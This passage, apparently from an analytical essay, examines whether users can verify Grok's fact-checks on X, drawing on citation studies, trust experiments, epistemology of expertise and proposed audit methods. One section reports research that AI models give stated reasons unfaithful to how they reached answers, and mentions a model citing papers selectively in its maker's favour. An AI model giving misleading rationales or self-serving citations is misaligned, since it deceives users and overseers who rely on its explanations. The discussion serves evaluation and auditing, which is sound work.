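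The model can cite more. In the same study, Grok 4.3 cited an average of 5.7 pages when researchers used it through the API. When Suzgun and colleagues told every chatbot to cite its sources, Grok 4 gave at least one link in 88.1% of its answers. So a user who is told only that "reports say" something has a good chance of getting a link if she asks for one.

### From a named source to a supported claim

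When a reply names a source, the user still has to check whether the source exists, supports the claim, and is reliable.

Most cited sources now exist. Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of links appeared to be invented, meaning the page was missing and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tested three AI models on unsolved biomedical questions, also found that nearly all citations were real, except those from one model that often made up clinical trial numbers.

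But many real sources don't fully support the claim they are cited for. Of 4,649 real citations in *OpenBioRQ*, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were to the wrong paper. A second AI judge put the share citing the wrong paper at 10.6%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined the AI summaries above Google's search results, using medical questions. An automated checker found that the cited pages supported 47.1% of 12,175 statements. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

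Other estimates are much more favorable. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that Xu and colleagues judged only about 11% of 98,020 claims to be insufficiently supported. Part of the gap may come from the subject matter, since medical claims are hard to support in full. The results also depend on what counts as support. Amani and colleagues found that the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases, but that many other claims were supported by a different link in the same answer or by a page the chatbot had found but not cited.

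A user who opens a link and doesn't find the claim there has not shown that the claim is false. Amani and colleagues had an AI judge score the accuracy of individual claims out of 5. In the Grok chats, claims that the adjacent citation supported averaged 4.40, claims that rested on an uncited page averaged 4.26, and claims they couldn't trace to any page averaged 3.40. Claims with a supporting page therefore scored much higher than claims without one, but it made little difference whether that page was cited. At least 15% of all claims had no supporting page.

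A chatbot that cites sources more often doesn't necessarily get more answers right. In the BBC test, GPT-5 gave a source in 97.8% of its answers and chose the right option 85.0% of the time, while Grok 4 gave sources less often and was right 95.0% of the time. Grok's result is strong, but the questions were multiple choice and about stories that are easy to find online. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, Grok's score fell by 13 points.

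The source also has to be reliable. The same survey of AI search cites work by Vykopal and colleagues, who found that between 71.4% and 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. It also cites an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos in which a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 cited pages as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate, but the reader may unknowingly be checking one chatbot's answer against another's text. In the donated chats, Reddit and YouTube were among the sites Grok's searches returned most often. These can be good sources for what somebody posted, but often not for whether it was true.

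Sometimes a source that Grok cites is itself based on something Grok said. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a study of Grokipedia, found that the encyclopedia cited Grok's account on X 232 times and linked to 1,050 shared conversations with Grok. One article, about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, cites a chat where someone asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok described the results as partly speculative, but a claim from that chat appears near the start of the article. A user who saw only "according to Grokipedia" would not know that the evidence was an earlier answer from the same chatbot.

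These problems add up. If 98% of named sources exist, half of those fully support the claim, and 80% of those are reliable, only about 39% of replies that name a source pass all three checks. This is an illustration, because the figures come from different systems and the problems may overlap. A verdict can also be right when its citation is bad. *OpenBioRQ* found no detectable link between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded.

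### Whether people open the links

Few people open the sources an AI cites. Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one, according to Pew Research Center research quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*.

People don't check much more when researchers ask them to judge the answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine systems, including Grok 3. The students looked most at ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction with the systems above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to draw firm conclusions about the public from, but the result fits the larger studies.

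A link can increase trust even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate how much they trusted the replies. Some replies had no citations, some had real ones, and some had links taken at random from other people's questions. Both real and random citations raised trust, though random ones raised it less. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

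Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Links raised trust equally whether they were valid, broken or invented, and the effect was stronger among people with less education. Ding's participants may have been better at telling good links from bad because the random links they saw were visibly off topic, whereas an invented link can look right.

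Checking the links seems to help. Ding and colleagues counted a citation as checked if the person moved the mouse over it to see the address, which people did for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%). Answers whose random citations people had checked scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People chose for themselves whether to check, so those who did may have been more suspicious to begin with. Still, a link that nobody opens raises trust without adding evidence, and the extra trust disappeared among people who checked.

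### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Replies can also contain reasons, such as "this photo is fake because the sign is misspelt". The misspelling may not have led Grok to its verdict, though a reader will naturally assume that it did.

Many models write out their reasoning in steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines this reasoning as faithful if the question affects the answer through the written steps. If something in the question affects the answer directly, the steps can look sensible and match the answer without having produced it.

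To test whether a model's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answer, researchers plant a hint, such as a note suggesting the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which planting such hints or reordering the options changed models' answers but not the reasons they gave. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews similar results and cites a study by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models can keep writing out reasons long after they have settled on an answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), other researchers have found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use as well as in tests with planted hints.

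*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't reach the answer without it. The written steps may therefore be a better guide when a post takes several searches to resolve than when it repeats a famous rumour. But a user on X sees only a short reply, not these steps, and *Lie to Me* cites a finding that the text a model displays may be less faithful than its internal reasoning.

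The direct method can still work despite this. If Grok links to an older copy of a photo and the user sees that it dates from 2019, she has good evidence that the photo doesn't show last night's events, however Grok found the link and even if it had already reached the verdict "false".

Unfaithful reasons matter more if the user wants to know why Grok reached a verdict. Even if its explanation is sensible, Grok's instructions, its owner's interests or the wording of the question may have determined the verdict. The reasons may also be selective, like the papers that Claude Fable 5 cited when the job offer came from Anthropic.

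*Position* (2026) describes a test that a user can adapt. If the stated reason was decisive, changing it should change the answer. If Grok cites a misspelt sign as evidence that the photo is fake, she can crop out the sign and ask again. If Grok still calls the photo fake but gives a new reason, the sign probably didn't decide the first answer. One attempt doesn't prove this, because the second search may have found something new.

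### A statistic she can trace and a video she cannot

Suppose a post claims that only 1% of people click the sources in Google's AI summaries, and Grok replies that this is true, according to Pew. A quick search would seem to confirm it, since a headline in The Decoder reads *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*.

The post misstates a real figure from Pew. Pew found that people clicked a link in the summary in "just 1% of all visits to pages with such a summary", which doesn't show how many people click. If 100 people each saw 20 summaries and 20 of those people clicked once, that would be 20 clicks in 2,000 visits, or 1%, even though a fifth of the people had clicked.

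Pew also explains that when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, it counted any click on that link towards the summary, so the true rate may be slightly lower. The data come from 900 American adults in March 2025, so they may not support a post about the whole world or the present day. The user can notice all this without training in statistics, and once she has read Pew's page she no longer depends on Grok for the figure.

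Suzgun and colleagues found this kind of error in about a third of the wrong answers (32.7%). The chatbot had found a page on the right subject but with different details, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but some chatbots took 10% to 12% from English-language pages. Anyone who opened those pages would have found the number there and might not have noticed that it measured something else.

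Suppose someone posts a video as footage of last night's air strike, and Grok calls it genuine and cites several news reports, as it did with the fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv.

| What the user checks | The 1% statistic | The air-strike video |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply name a source? | Yes, Pew | Yes, news reports |
| Does the source exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support the claim? | No, because it counts visits and the post counts people | No, because the reports are about the strikes and not the video |
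| Is it reliable? | Yes, Pew collected the data itself | Probably, but only about the strikes |
| What can she conclude? | The post misstates a real figure | Nothing yet about the video |

A user could disprove the claim within minutes by finding an older copy of the video with an image search. If the search finds nothing, she has learned very little, because a newly made AI video has no older copy. She can't confirm the claim until someone traces the footage.

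### What a user can check alone

If Grok's reply refers only to "reports", a user can ask which page contains the evidence and what it shows. She should open the link that matters most to the verdict. Most browsers can search a page for a word or number, so she can usually find the relevant sentence in under a minute. For a statistic, she should check that the figures in the post and on the page measure the same thing for the same place and date. If the page takes the figure from another source, she should trace it to the organisation that collected the data.

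For a photo or video, she should check whether the source discusses that particular image and not just the event.

She should also search for evidence against the verdict, because a reply with accurate links can still leave out the strongest objection. For a quotation, the full speech or interview is often enough to show whether Grok omitted something important. For a claim about what caused prices to rise, she may find good sources on both sides and be unable to judge between them, even if Grok's links are accurate.

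## Can users apply these tests without already knowing whom to trust?

Almost every check a user can make on Grok depends on trusting somebody else. For example, she can compare a statistic with Pew's own page, or a photograph with the original that journalists found. These checks won't persuade a user who thinks Pew and the journalists are biased, however carefully he makes them.

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), argues that this difficulty affects all five of Goldman's kinds of evidence. He thinks they help people who already trust the right sources but do very little for others.

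### Levy's argument

Levy agrees with Goldman that the tests are the right ones for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones. He thinks people already use them and often gain knowledge by doing so. But he objects to Goldman's further hope that the tests would answer Hardwig by giving laypeople good reasons for picking one expert over another. If they did, we could say of two people who believe opposite experts that one is trusting well and the other badly.

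Levy argues that novices can't apply the tests in the disputes where they need them most, because applying them there takes expertise. One of his examples is Goldman's test of independence, which has novices discount experts who merely repeat one another. People who reject climate science make this complaint when they accuse climate scientists of groupthink. But scientists have to rely on one another. A biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust, and co-authors usually can't repeat each other's work. How much reliance is too much varies from field to field, and Levy thinks only someone who knows the field can tell.

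Fifty news sites that repeat the Associated Press's election count all depend on one source, and so do fifty that repeat one anonymous post. A user can often see this from the links. But to know that only the first fifty are right to defer to their source, she has to know something about how the agency counts votes, or already trust it.

Levy uses a car mechanic to show the limits of track records. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work, which is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. The driver could ask how often other people's mechanics recommend new pads, but those people may drive on different roads or brake harder. In bigger disputes, people disagree about what counts as a success. COVID lockdowns probably prevented many deaths and probably also did harm through isolation and lost income, and experts still dispute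 whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality. If experts can't agree on which past predictions came true, a novice can hardly use those predictions to choose between them.

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgement in a field that isn't theirs, such as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm, and they generally treat such judgements as unreliable. Levy argues that novices do much the same thing, with less training, when they decide which side of a scientific dispute has the better record or the funding less likely to corrupt it.

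According to Levy, novices use the tests to extend trust they already have. A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader both see an expert introduced with a job title, and neither looks up the expert's publications. Each relies on the outlet to have chosen someone suitable. Levy thinks both are behaving rationally. If one of them ends up with false beliefs about the climate, it is usually because they started with an unreliable outlet, and more diligent checking would not have helped.

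The same thing can happen with Grok. One user learns that Musk owns it and sees a conflict of interest, while another sees an owner who will stand up to a biased press. Both apply Goldman's test of interests, but they reach opposite conclusions because they already disagreed about Musk.

### Do people lack the ability or the inclination?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had earlier taken a much more hopeful view in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Citizens vote on policies that depend on science they can't assess, which seems to make democracy and good policy hard to combine. Anderson replies that citizens have a second-order capacity to judge the researchers even when they can't judge the research. She assumes only that they have a high-school education and access to the web, and she counts information as available only if it appears in the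 first few results of a simple search or in prominent links from them.

Anderson asks citizens to judge whether scientists are qualified, honest and willing to answer their critics, and then whether most of the trustworthy ones agree. Citizens can do much of this by looking people up. She ranks expertise from laypeople at the bottom, through scientists in other fields, to the leaders of the field at the top. Warning signs of dishonesty include taking money from someone with a stake in the claim and repeatedly citing research that doesn't support it.

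Her test of whether people answer criticism needs no outside source. For example, someone insists that there are no fossils showing one species changing into another, and a paleontologist replies with a series of whale ancestors that gradually lose their hind limbs while their nostrils move to the top of the head. If the first person just repeats the original claim, even a reader who knows nothing about fossils can see that they haven't answered the criticism.

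Anderson tried her method on global warming. Her search led her to Wikipedia, and from there to a survey of scientific papers in which 75% accepted that humans are changing the climate, 25% took no position, and none rejected the idea. She concluded that the evidence of agreement was easy to find. She thought many Americans still doubted the agreement because they were not inclined to use such a method, though they could. She blamed irresponsible media, social networks divided by party, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings clash with their values.

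Levy thinks laypeople lack the ability too. A climate sceptic who carefully checked credentials would find that some people who cast doubt on climate science have very good ones. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaign to cast such doubt, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Anderson's demonstration also depends on the searcher accepting what Wikipedia reports. A user who prefers Grokipedia would start from a different page, and Google now often places an AI-written summary above the results, so Anderson's searcher might read an AI's assessment first.

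The fossil example is the best evidence against Levy, because the reader can judge the exchange without trusting either side. But the test catches only people who argue clumsily. Anderson accepts that if the denier had falsely replied that two of the whale ancestors were reptiles, the reply would have had the form of a proper answer, and a layperson could not have faulted it on this test.

Testing whether a source answers objections is nearly useless on a chatbot, which will give a proper-looking answer to almost any objection. Anderson's test of citations also works poorly on chatbots. In a person, repeatedly citing research that doesn't support the claim suggests dishonesty, but chatbots often do it by mistake, even when their makers have nothing to gain. Her test of agreement needs a body of settled work, which doesn't exist for a video posted an hour ago. On scientific questions, she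 advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and a user waiting for news of an air strike could do the same.

Johnny Brennan, whom Levy also discusses, argued in 2020 that people who already hold a false view are the least likely to use Anderson's tests correctly. He suggests that novices also examine how well they choose experts. He also worries that a novice may not know when an expert has strayed outside their field, and gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Levy thinks this case is even harder than Brennan allows, because climate science needs physicists, so Happer's training doesn't show that he is outside his field.

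Users can examine their own judgment more easily with a chatbot. Suppose a user saves Grok's verdicts and records whether she welcomed each one and whether she believed it. Once the claims are settled, she finds that she believed nine of ten welcome verdicts and three of ten unwelcome ones, though both kinds were right equally often. She learns that she mostly believed the verdicts she liked. She needs no expertise for this, only claims whose outcome everybody accepts. But she still has to find out which verdicts to believe.

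Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* (2017), traces the difficulty to the division of labour, which also divides knowledge and leaves each of us with only a tiny part of it. Levy draws on Guerrero to identify two limits of the tests. First, a smooth reply that convinces a layperson may show only that the speaker is practised at arguing. Second, interests can affect both sides of a dispute, since scientists also need grants and want prestige. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

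### Does Grok's word count for something by default?

Goldman discusses two philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who think that people can reasonably believe what they are told without first testing the speaker. Burge holds that we may accept a statement that we understand and that somebody presents as true, unless we have stronger reasons not to. Foley holds that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special evidence that those people are reliable.

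Both want to avoid the conclusion that we know very little. We would know very little if we had to prove that people are generally reliable before trusting them, because nobody has personally checked enough of what others say to prove it. Goldman is not sure the problem is that serious. A small child hears adults talk about the cat or the toy under the piano and can see that they are looking at it. The child therefore has early evidence that people usually talk about things they are in a position to know.

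The reasons for default trust apply less well to a chatbot than to a person. Grok's replies might seem to qualify under Burge's principle because, as Goldman quotes it, the principle doesn't specify who or what must present the statement. But Foley's version, according to Goldman, rests partly on other people's similarity to me. If I trust my own eyes and judgement, and you are much like me, I have some reason to trust yours. Grok is connected to people through the text it learned from, but it also follows a company's instructions and has never witnessed an event such as a missile strike. Users also lack the evidence about Grok that children gain about people by watching them look at things and then describe them correctly.

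Even if Grok does get default credit, good reasons for doubt can remove it. Musk's interests provide such reasons for some claims but not for others. A user who agrees with Burge could therefore accept Grok's answer about a football score and still doubt its verdict on a SpaceX rocket.

But default trust doesn't help much when someone is checking a post, because the post's author gets it too. When Grok answers "false", Grok and the post can't both be right, and Goldman points out that default trust supports each equally. When Grok answers "true", default trust supports a claim that the user could have accepted before she began to doubt it. To trust Grok over the post, she needs evidence about Grok, so she still has to apply Goldman's tests.

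### Does a machine's track record escape Levy's argument?

Levy's objections to track records concern people, and a machine's record is much easier to build. Nobody can show a mechanic 5,000 cars whose faults are already known. A researcher can send a chatbot 5,000 claims with known answers in a day. If it gets 4,500 right, the usual 95% margin of error is less than one percentage point either way, since

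1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 5,000) ≈ 0.008

A user who collects her own verdicts would need years to get even a rough estimate.

For many claims on X, people agree about what counts as a correct verdict. This answers part of Levy's argument that track records fail in lasting disputes because people disagree about what counts as success. Republicans and Democrats, for example, can both read the record of a Senate vote and tell, without expertise, whether Grok's verdict on it is right.

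Levy replies that when a record is that easy to read, the dispute doesn't usually last, so if track records could help, we would already have used them. That is plausible for doctors, whose profession has had centuries to build a reputation, but much less so for a chatbot that its maker may replace within months. A new test result could give users information that neither they nor the institutions they trust have had time to absorb.

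Levy uses a chatbot to show that some successes are easy to see. He can't explain how ChatGPT works, but he can tell when it breaks down because it produces nonsense or nothing. A fact-checking system, however, usually fails by giving a fluent but wrong verdict, so the user can't see the failure and somebody has to test for it.

Whoever runs the test chooses the questions, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose a system is right about 95% of claims that have a plain answer and 60% of politically contested ones. It would score 91.5% on a test where 90% of the questions have a plain answer, but 70.5% on one where only 30% do. Both scores are accurate, but a user who sees only one can't tell which test is closer to the mix of claims she asks about.

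Someone also has to grade the chatbot's answers. In the February version of the study by Renault and colleagues, professional fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. If two of them graded the same chatbot, and it sided with the first on every post they disputed, it would score 36 points higher with the first than with the second. A real gap would probably be much smaller, but a user couldn't tell which score to believe without knowing whose ratings were better. This is Levy's problem again, and it arises mostly on the political claims that people care about most.

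One way to avoid having to know whom to trust is to have people with opposing views rate the fact-checks. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a three-month test on X in which an AI system wrote 1,614 notes, and people wrote 1,332 on the same posts. Community Notes contributors with different viewpoints rated both kinds. A Republican and a Democrat could each accept such a result without trusting the other party's experts. But the ratings measure approval rather than accuracy, and users would still have to trust X to run the scoring fairly.

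A user can also test the system on a subject she knows, without relying on anyone else to say which answers are right. A nurse could ask Grok about drug doses and hospital routines, and a referee could ask about the offside rule. Goldman describes how scientists do this with their colleagues, using the philosopher Philip Kitcher's term "calibration". In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own knowledge of the subject to judge how reliable a colleague is. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of people she has already judged this way.

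The nurse would then know something about Grok's answers on nursing. To apply that knowledge to an air strike, she would have to assume that Grok is equally good at both subjects, and Levy thinks that judging how well a skill carries over between fields itself requires expertise. But researchers can measure this for an AI system by testing it on both subjects, which is how they learned that Claude Opus 4.8 was less accurate about the climate.

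So Levy's argument is weaker for machines than for people when the claims have clear answers and the tests are large. When the claims are contested and someone has to decide what the right answer is, the argument is nearly as strong for machines as for people. Users who read someone else's results also have to trust whoever ran the test, which is a problem for auditors to solve.

### How people respond to AI verdicts

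Several experiments have measured how laypeople respond when an AI system gives them a verdict. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, tested 705 American adults with chatbots that the researchers had made lean left or right. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, searched only news sites of their own leaning, and had instructions to express that side's principles. They also had to cite professional fact-checkers or similar sources where possible, which helped them label between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline.

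Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about them, and rated them again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people picked one. Nobody told participants that the chatbots were liberal or conservative, but they saw examples of the outlets each one used, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart. Most correctly guessed which way the chatbots leaned.

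| Headline and verdict | Average change in trust, study 1 | Average change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot answered "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot answered "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, chatbot answered "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, chatbot answered "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot answered "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
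| False headline, chatbot answered "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust in them about as much as correct verdicts raised it. A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust too, though it should leave a reader's trust roughly unchanged. Levy would expect this of novices who can't tell a good verdict from a bad one.

People were less swayed when a chatbot wrongly called a headline true. A "True" verdict raised their trust in false headlines only a quarter to a half as much as in true ones, even though trust in false headlines started lower and had more room to rise. Participants may have already suspected that these headlines were wrong, or the chatbots may have offered weaker evidence for them. There were far fewer wrong verdicts than right ones, so the averages for wrong verdicts are less certain.

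The benefit to users therefore depended heavily on how often the chatbots were right. If people always reacted as they did in the first study, and the chatbot never answered "Unverifiable", a chatbot that judged 90% of true headlines correctly would raise trust in true headlines by an average of 0.74 points. One that judged 70% correctly would raise it by only 0.36.

Trust moved in the same direction whether or not a chatbot shared the participant's politics, though the researchers had expected politics to matter more. The main exception was in the first study, when true headlines suited the other side. Trust then rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant, and more if it seemed moderate. If people trusted a chatbot only when they already trusted its sources, conservatives should have dismissed one that relied on The Guardian and MSNBC. He and colleagues also cite earlier research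 in which warning labels from professional fact-checkers influenced even people who distrusted them.

People's choices of chatbot fit Levy's view better. In the second study, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Someone who would have believed either chatbot can still hear from only one. Users on X also choose which chatbot to ask. Republicans outnumber Democrats among the people who ask Grok for fact-checks, and Renault and colleagues found the reverse among those who ask Perplexity.

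They also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks changed the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies. When the researchers named the system, reactions to Grok split by party, but reactions to Perplexity did not. The split looks like existing opinions of Musk carried over to his chatbot. A defender of Goldman could answer that some participants were sensibly discounting a system whose owner takes sides, but both parties were judging the same system, and if they had been applying the same test to the same facts, they should have reacted more alike.

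The two experiments are compatible. The chatbots that He and colleagues built were unknown, and people had to work out their political leaning from a list of outlets, while Grok has a famous owner. An owner people already love or hate may affect them more than a leaning they have to work out. Neither experiment reproduces X, where users choose which posts to ask about. He and colleagues' participants also had to consult a chatbot before they could rate a headline again, and nobody rated the headlines twice without one. Some of the change may therefore come from people doing what they thought the study wanted.

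An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw what ChatGPT 3.5 wrote about each headline, and others saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, but ChatGPT's answers made no significant difference.

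The model correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It called 4 of the true ones false and was unsure about the other 13. Belief in the four true headlines it called false fell by almost 13 points among people who had to read its answers. Belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points. In He and colleagues' study, by contrast, the label "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines.

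He and colleagues suspect that they got a better result because their system had web search and fact-checking instructions, the headlines were recent, and participants had a live conversation instead of seeing screenshots. ChatGPT 3.5 is now a very old model, so its failure to improve discernment is weak evidence about today's systems. The finding that people in both experiments followed some of the AI's mistakes is more likely to hold.

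These results partly confirm Levy's account, but it is also rather hard to refute. If people believe a chatbot that shares their politics, they are extending trust from their party. If they believe one that doesn't, Levy could answer that they are extending trust from computers in general, and He and colleagues do suggest that people tend to see AI as objective. A sharper test, which none of these three experiments ran, would teach Goldman's methods to one group of users and compare how well they and an untrained group reject wrong verdicts. If training helped people who began with bad sources as much as those who began with good ones, Levy would be wrong about the case that matters most to him.

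Levy's remedy is to spend less effort on advising novices and more on changing their environment. When towns grew and buyers no longer knew the sellers, governments regulated goods, and merchants set up trade associations and exchanges. He wants similar measures for information, so that the signs people already rely on, such as prominence or the backing of a trusted institution, go more often to sources that deserve them. He warns that this could give governments and companies power they would be tempted to abuse. X already controls many of those signs, including the button that summons Grok and the label on a Community Note, and it also owns the system they direct people to.

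## How could audits make these things checkable?

Levy wants societies to improve the signs that novices already rely on. An audit could do this for a platform-owned AI fact-checker. Someone other than the operator would run the tests that are too large or technical for one user to run, and would publish the results.

| Test | What a user can check alone | What outsiders can check now | What an audit must publish |
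|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | A few old verdicts on claims that have since been settled | Public replies, compared with professional fact-checkers' ratings | Accuracy on a random sample of real replies, by subject, with the graders' own rate of agreement |
| Interests | Who owns the system, and whether a claim affects the owner | Published system prompts, and API tests under different prompts | Error rates on matched claims that do and don't affect the owner, and a count of deleted replies |
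| Independence | Which answer came first, and whether two answers share links | Shared errors on exam-style questions, and open data on Community Notes | How often the system and its rivals are wrong about the same posts, and who operates each automated account |
| Argument | Whether one link exists and supports the claim | How many replies name a source | How many citations support the claim, with saved copies of the pages, system prompts and a dated log of versions |

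Nobody appears to have published everything in the last column for Grok. Most of it requires only ordinary statistics and access to the company's logs.

### Measuring the track record

The auditor should use replies the deployed bot has already given users, because the API version can behave differently. The sample must be random and come from the company's complete logs, since outsiders can collect only the replies they can still find. Wack and Warren recovered Grok's reply to 75.3% of the 47,899 queries they started with. For the rest, they found no reply, got an ambiguous result or did not check. If Grok were right in 80% of the replies that outsiders can find and 50% of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 73%.

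A panel then judges the posts. The graders should not see Grok's answers, so that a confident reply can't sway them. They should have different political views, and each should grade alone before any discussion. They should also wait a few weeks for more evidence to appear, and compare their ratings with the verdict Grok gave on the day. Grok may have answered "undecidable" about a claim that was settled the next morning, so the panel should record both whether the claim was true and whether anyone could have known at the time.

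The auditor must also publish how often the graders agreed. The two people who checked 100 of Grok's replies for Wack and Warren chose the same category for 84% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects this for luck. Two people choosing at random, with the same overall preferences, would have agreed about 33% of the time, so

κ = (0.84 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.76

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But those two people only had to decide what Grok had answered. Deciding whether a post is true is much harder, and the professionals whom Renault and colleagues hired agreed with each other much less often.

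The sample doesn't need to be enormous. If Grok is right about 80% of the time, the number of graded replies needed for a margin of error of three percentage points either way is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.03² ≈ 683

The panel won't be able to settle every post. If it can't settle one in five, the auditor needs to start with 854 replies to end up with 683. The auditor also needs to report the unsettled posts separately, because many of them will be the political claims people argue about most.

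If three graders each spent half an hour on every post, grading 683 posts would take about 1,025 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person. That is too much work for a user, but a company of X's size could easily pay for it.

A sample of 683 is too small to show how accurate Grok is on each subject. Questions about whether an image or video is genuine make up about 5% of requests, so the sample would include only about 34 of them, with a margin of error of 13 points. Since Grok's worst known mistakes involve images, the auditor should draw a separate sample of several hundred of these requests.

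### Testing for the owner's influence

To test for the owner's influence, the auditor can pair each claim that affects the owner with a similar one that doesn't. A post alleging that regulators fined SpaceX over a launch could be paired with one alleging that they fined Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company. The two groups of claims should be about equally recent and well reported, with the same share of true claims. Otherwise, those differences might explain a gap in accuracy.

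Suppose that Grok is right about 80% of the ordinary claims and 70% of those that affect Musk. To detect that difference by the usual statistical standards, the auditor needs this many claims in each group:

*n* = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 294

The 0.75 is the average of the two accuracy rates. Detecting a fall of only five percentage points would take about 1,100 claims per group, so an audit with 294 per group could easily miss a mild bias.

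The auditor can search the logs for Musk's name, his companies, their rivals and lawsuits against them, rather than sampling at random. Wack and Warren's 10% sample implies that people sent Grok about 479,000 similar requests in two months. If 1% of those affect the owner, the auditor would have nearly 4,800 to examine.

The auditor should also publish how often the errors helped or hurt each company. If Grok wrongly cleared SpaceX far more often than it wrongly accused the company, but made both mistakes about equally often with Blue Origin, ordinary inaccuracy would be unlikely to explain the difference.

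Accuracy scores leave out requests the system never answered. An audit should count, by subject, deleted replies, unanswered requests and posts for which X's own AI note writer declined to write a note. Outsiders could already attempt part of this, since X has published the code for training the model that chooses posts for its note writer. The model uses information such as likes, reposts, the author's followers and the text of the post. An auditor could retrain it, run it on matched posts about Musk and other executives, and check whether it excludes posts about one group more often.

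### Shared errors and the owners of accounts

Nobody has measured how often Grok and other chatbots are wrong about the same posts on X. An auditor could send a random sample of new requests to several other systems within a minute or two of Grok's reply, before later news reports could help them. For each of the other systems, the auditor would count how often both it and Grok were right, both were wrong, only Grok was wrong, and only the other system was wrong.

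If the auditor tested 683 posts and Grok and a second system were each right about 80% of the time, Grok would be wrong on about 137. If the second system were also wrong on 60% of those, with a margin of error of about eight points, a verdict on which the two systems agreed would be between 84% and 87% likely to be right. An audit large enough to measure accuracy can therefore also show users how much more likely a verdict is to be right when a second system agrees.

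For Community Notes, the auditor also has to find out who runs each automated account. Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had begun the entry process for AI note writers, of which 32 had submitted a note for rating and 19 were still active. They say it is hard to tell AI writers apart because an operator can run several accounts, change them over time or mix methods in one account.

X could let readers see which accounts share an operator by giving each operator a public identifier. Hobbyists could remain anonymous, but X should have to use its own name.

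### Citations, prompts and version logs

For each reply in the sample, an audit should list the pages the system opened and the ones it cited, with copies saved on the day. Graders can then report how many cited pages existed, how many supported the claim and how many were reliable. Grok names a source in 30.4% of its replies, so a sample of 683 would include about 208 replies with sources to check. The margin of error on a support rate of around 50% would then be seven percentage points. Reducing it to three points would take a sample of about 3,500 replies.

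X's entry exam for AI note writers already tests whether the links in their notes load, but not whether the linked pages support the notes. Miller and colleagues explain that at least 95% of an account's 50 most recent notes must contain links that load. Other checks screen for abuse and predict whether raters will find the notes helpful.

X's own writer uses a stricter check that compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the linked pages. If a note claims that a video is old, the source must show exactly the same footage. A note that fails once must pass all three further attempts. X has published the instructions for this check, and an audit could also report how often it lets a wrong note through.

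A published system prompt is less informative when the model was trained specifically for its task. X's writer uses two models, and one has a fairly short prompt because X trained it to write Community Notes. For a model like this, the auditor needs to know what the company rewarded during training and has to test the results.

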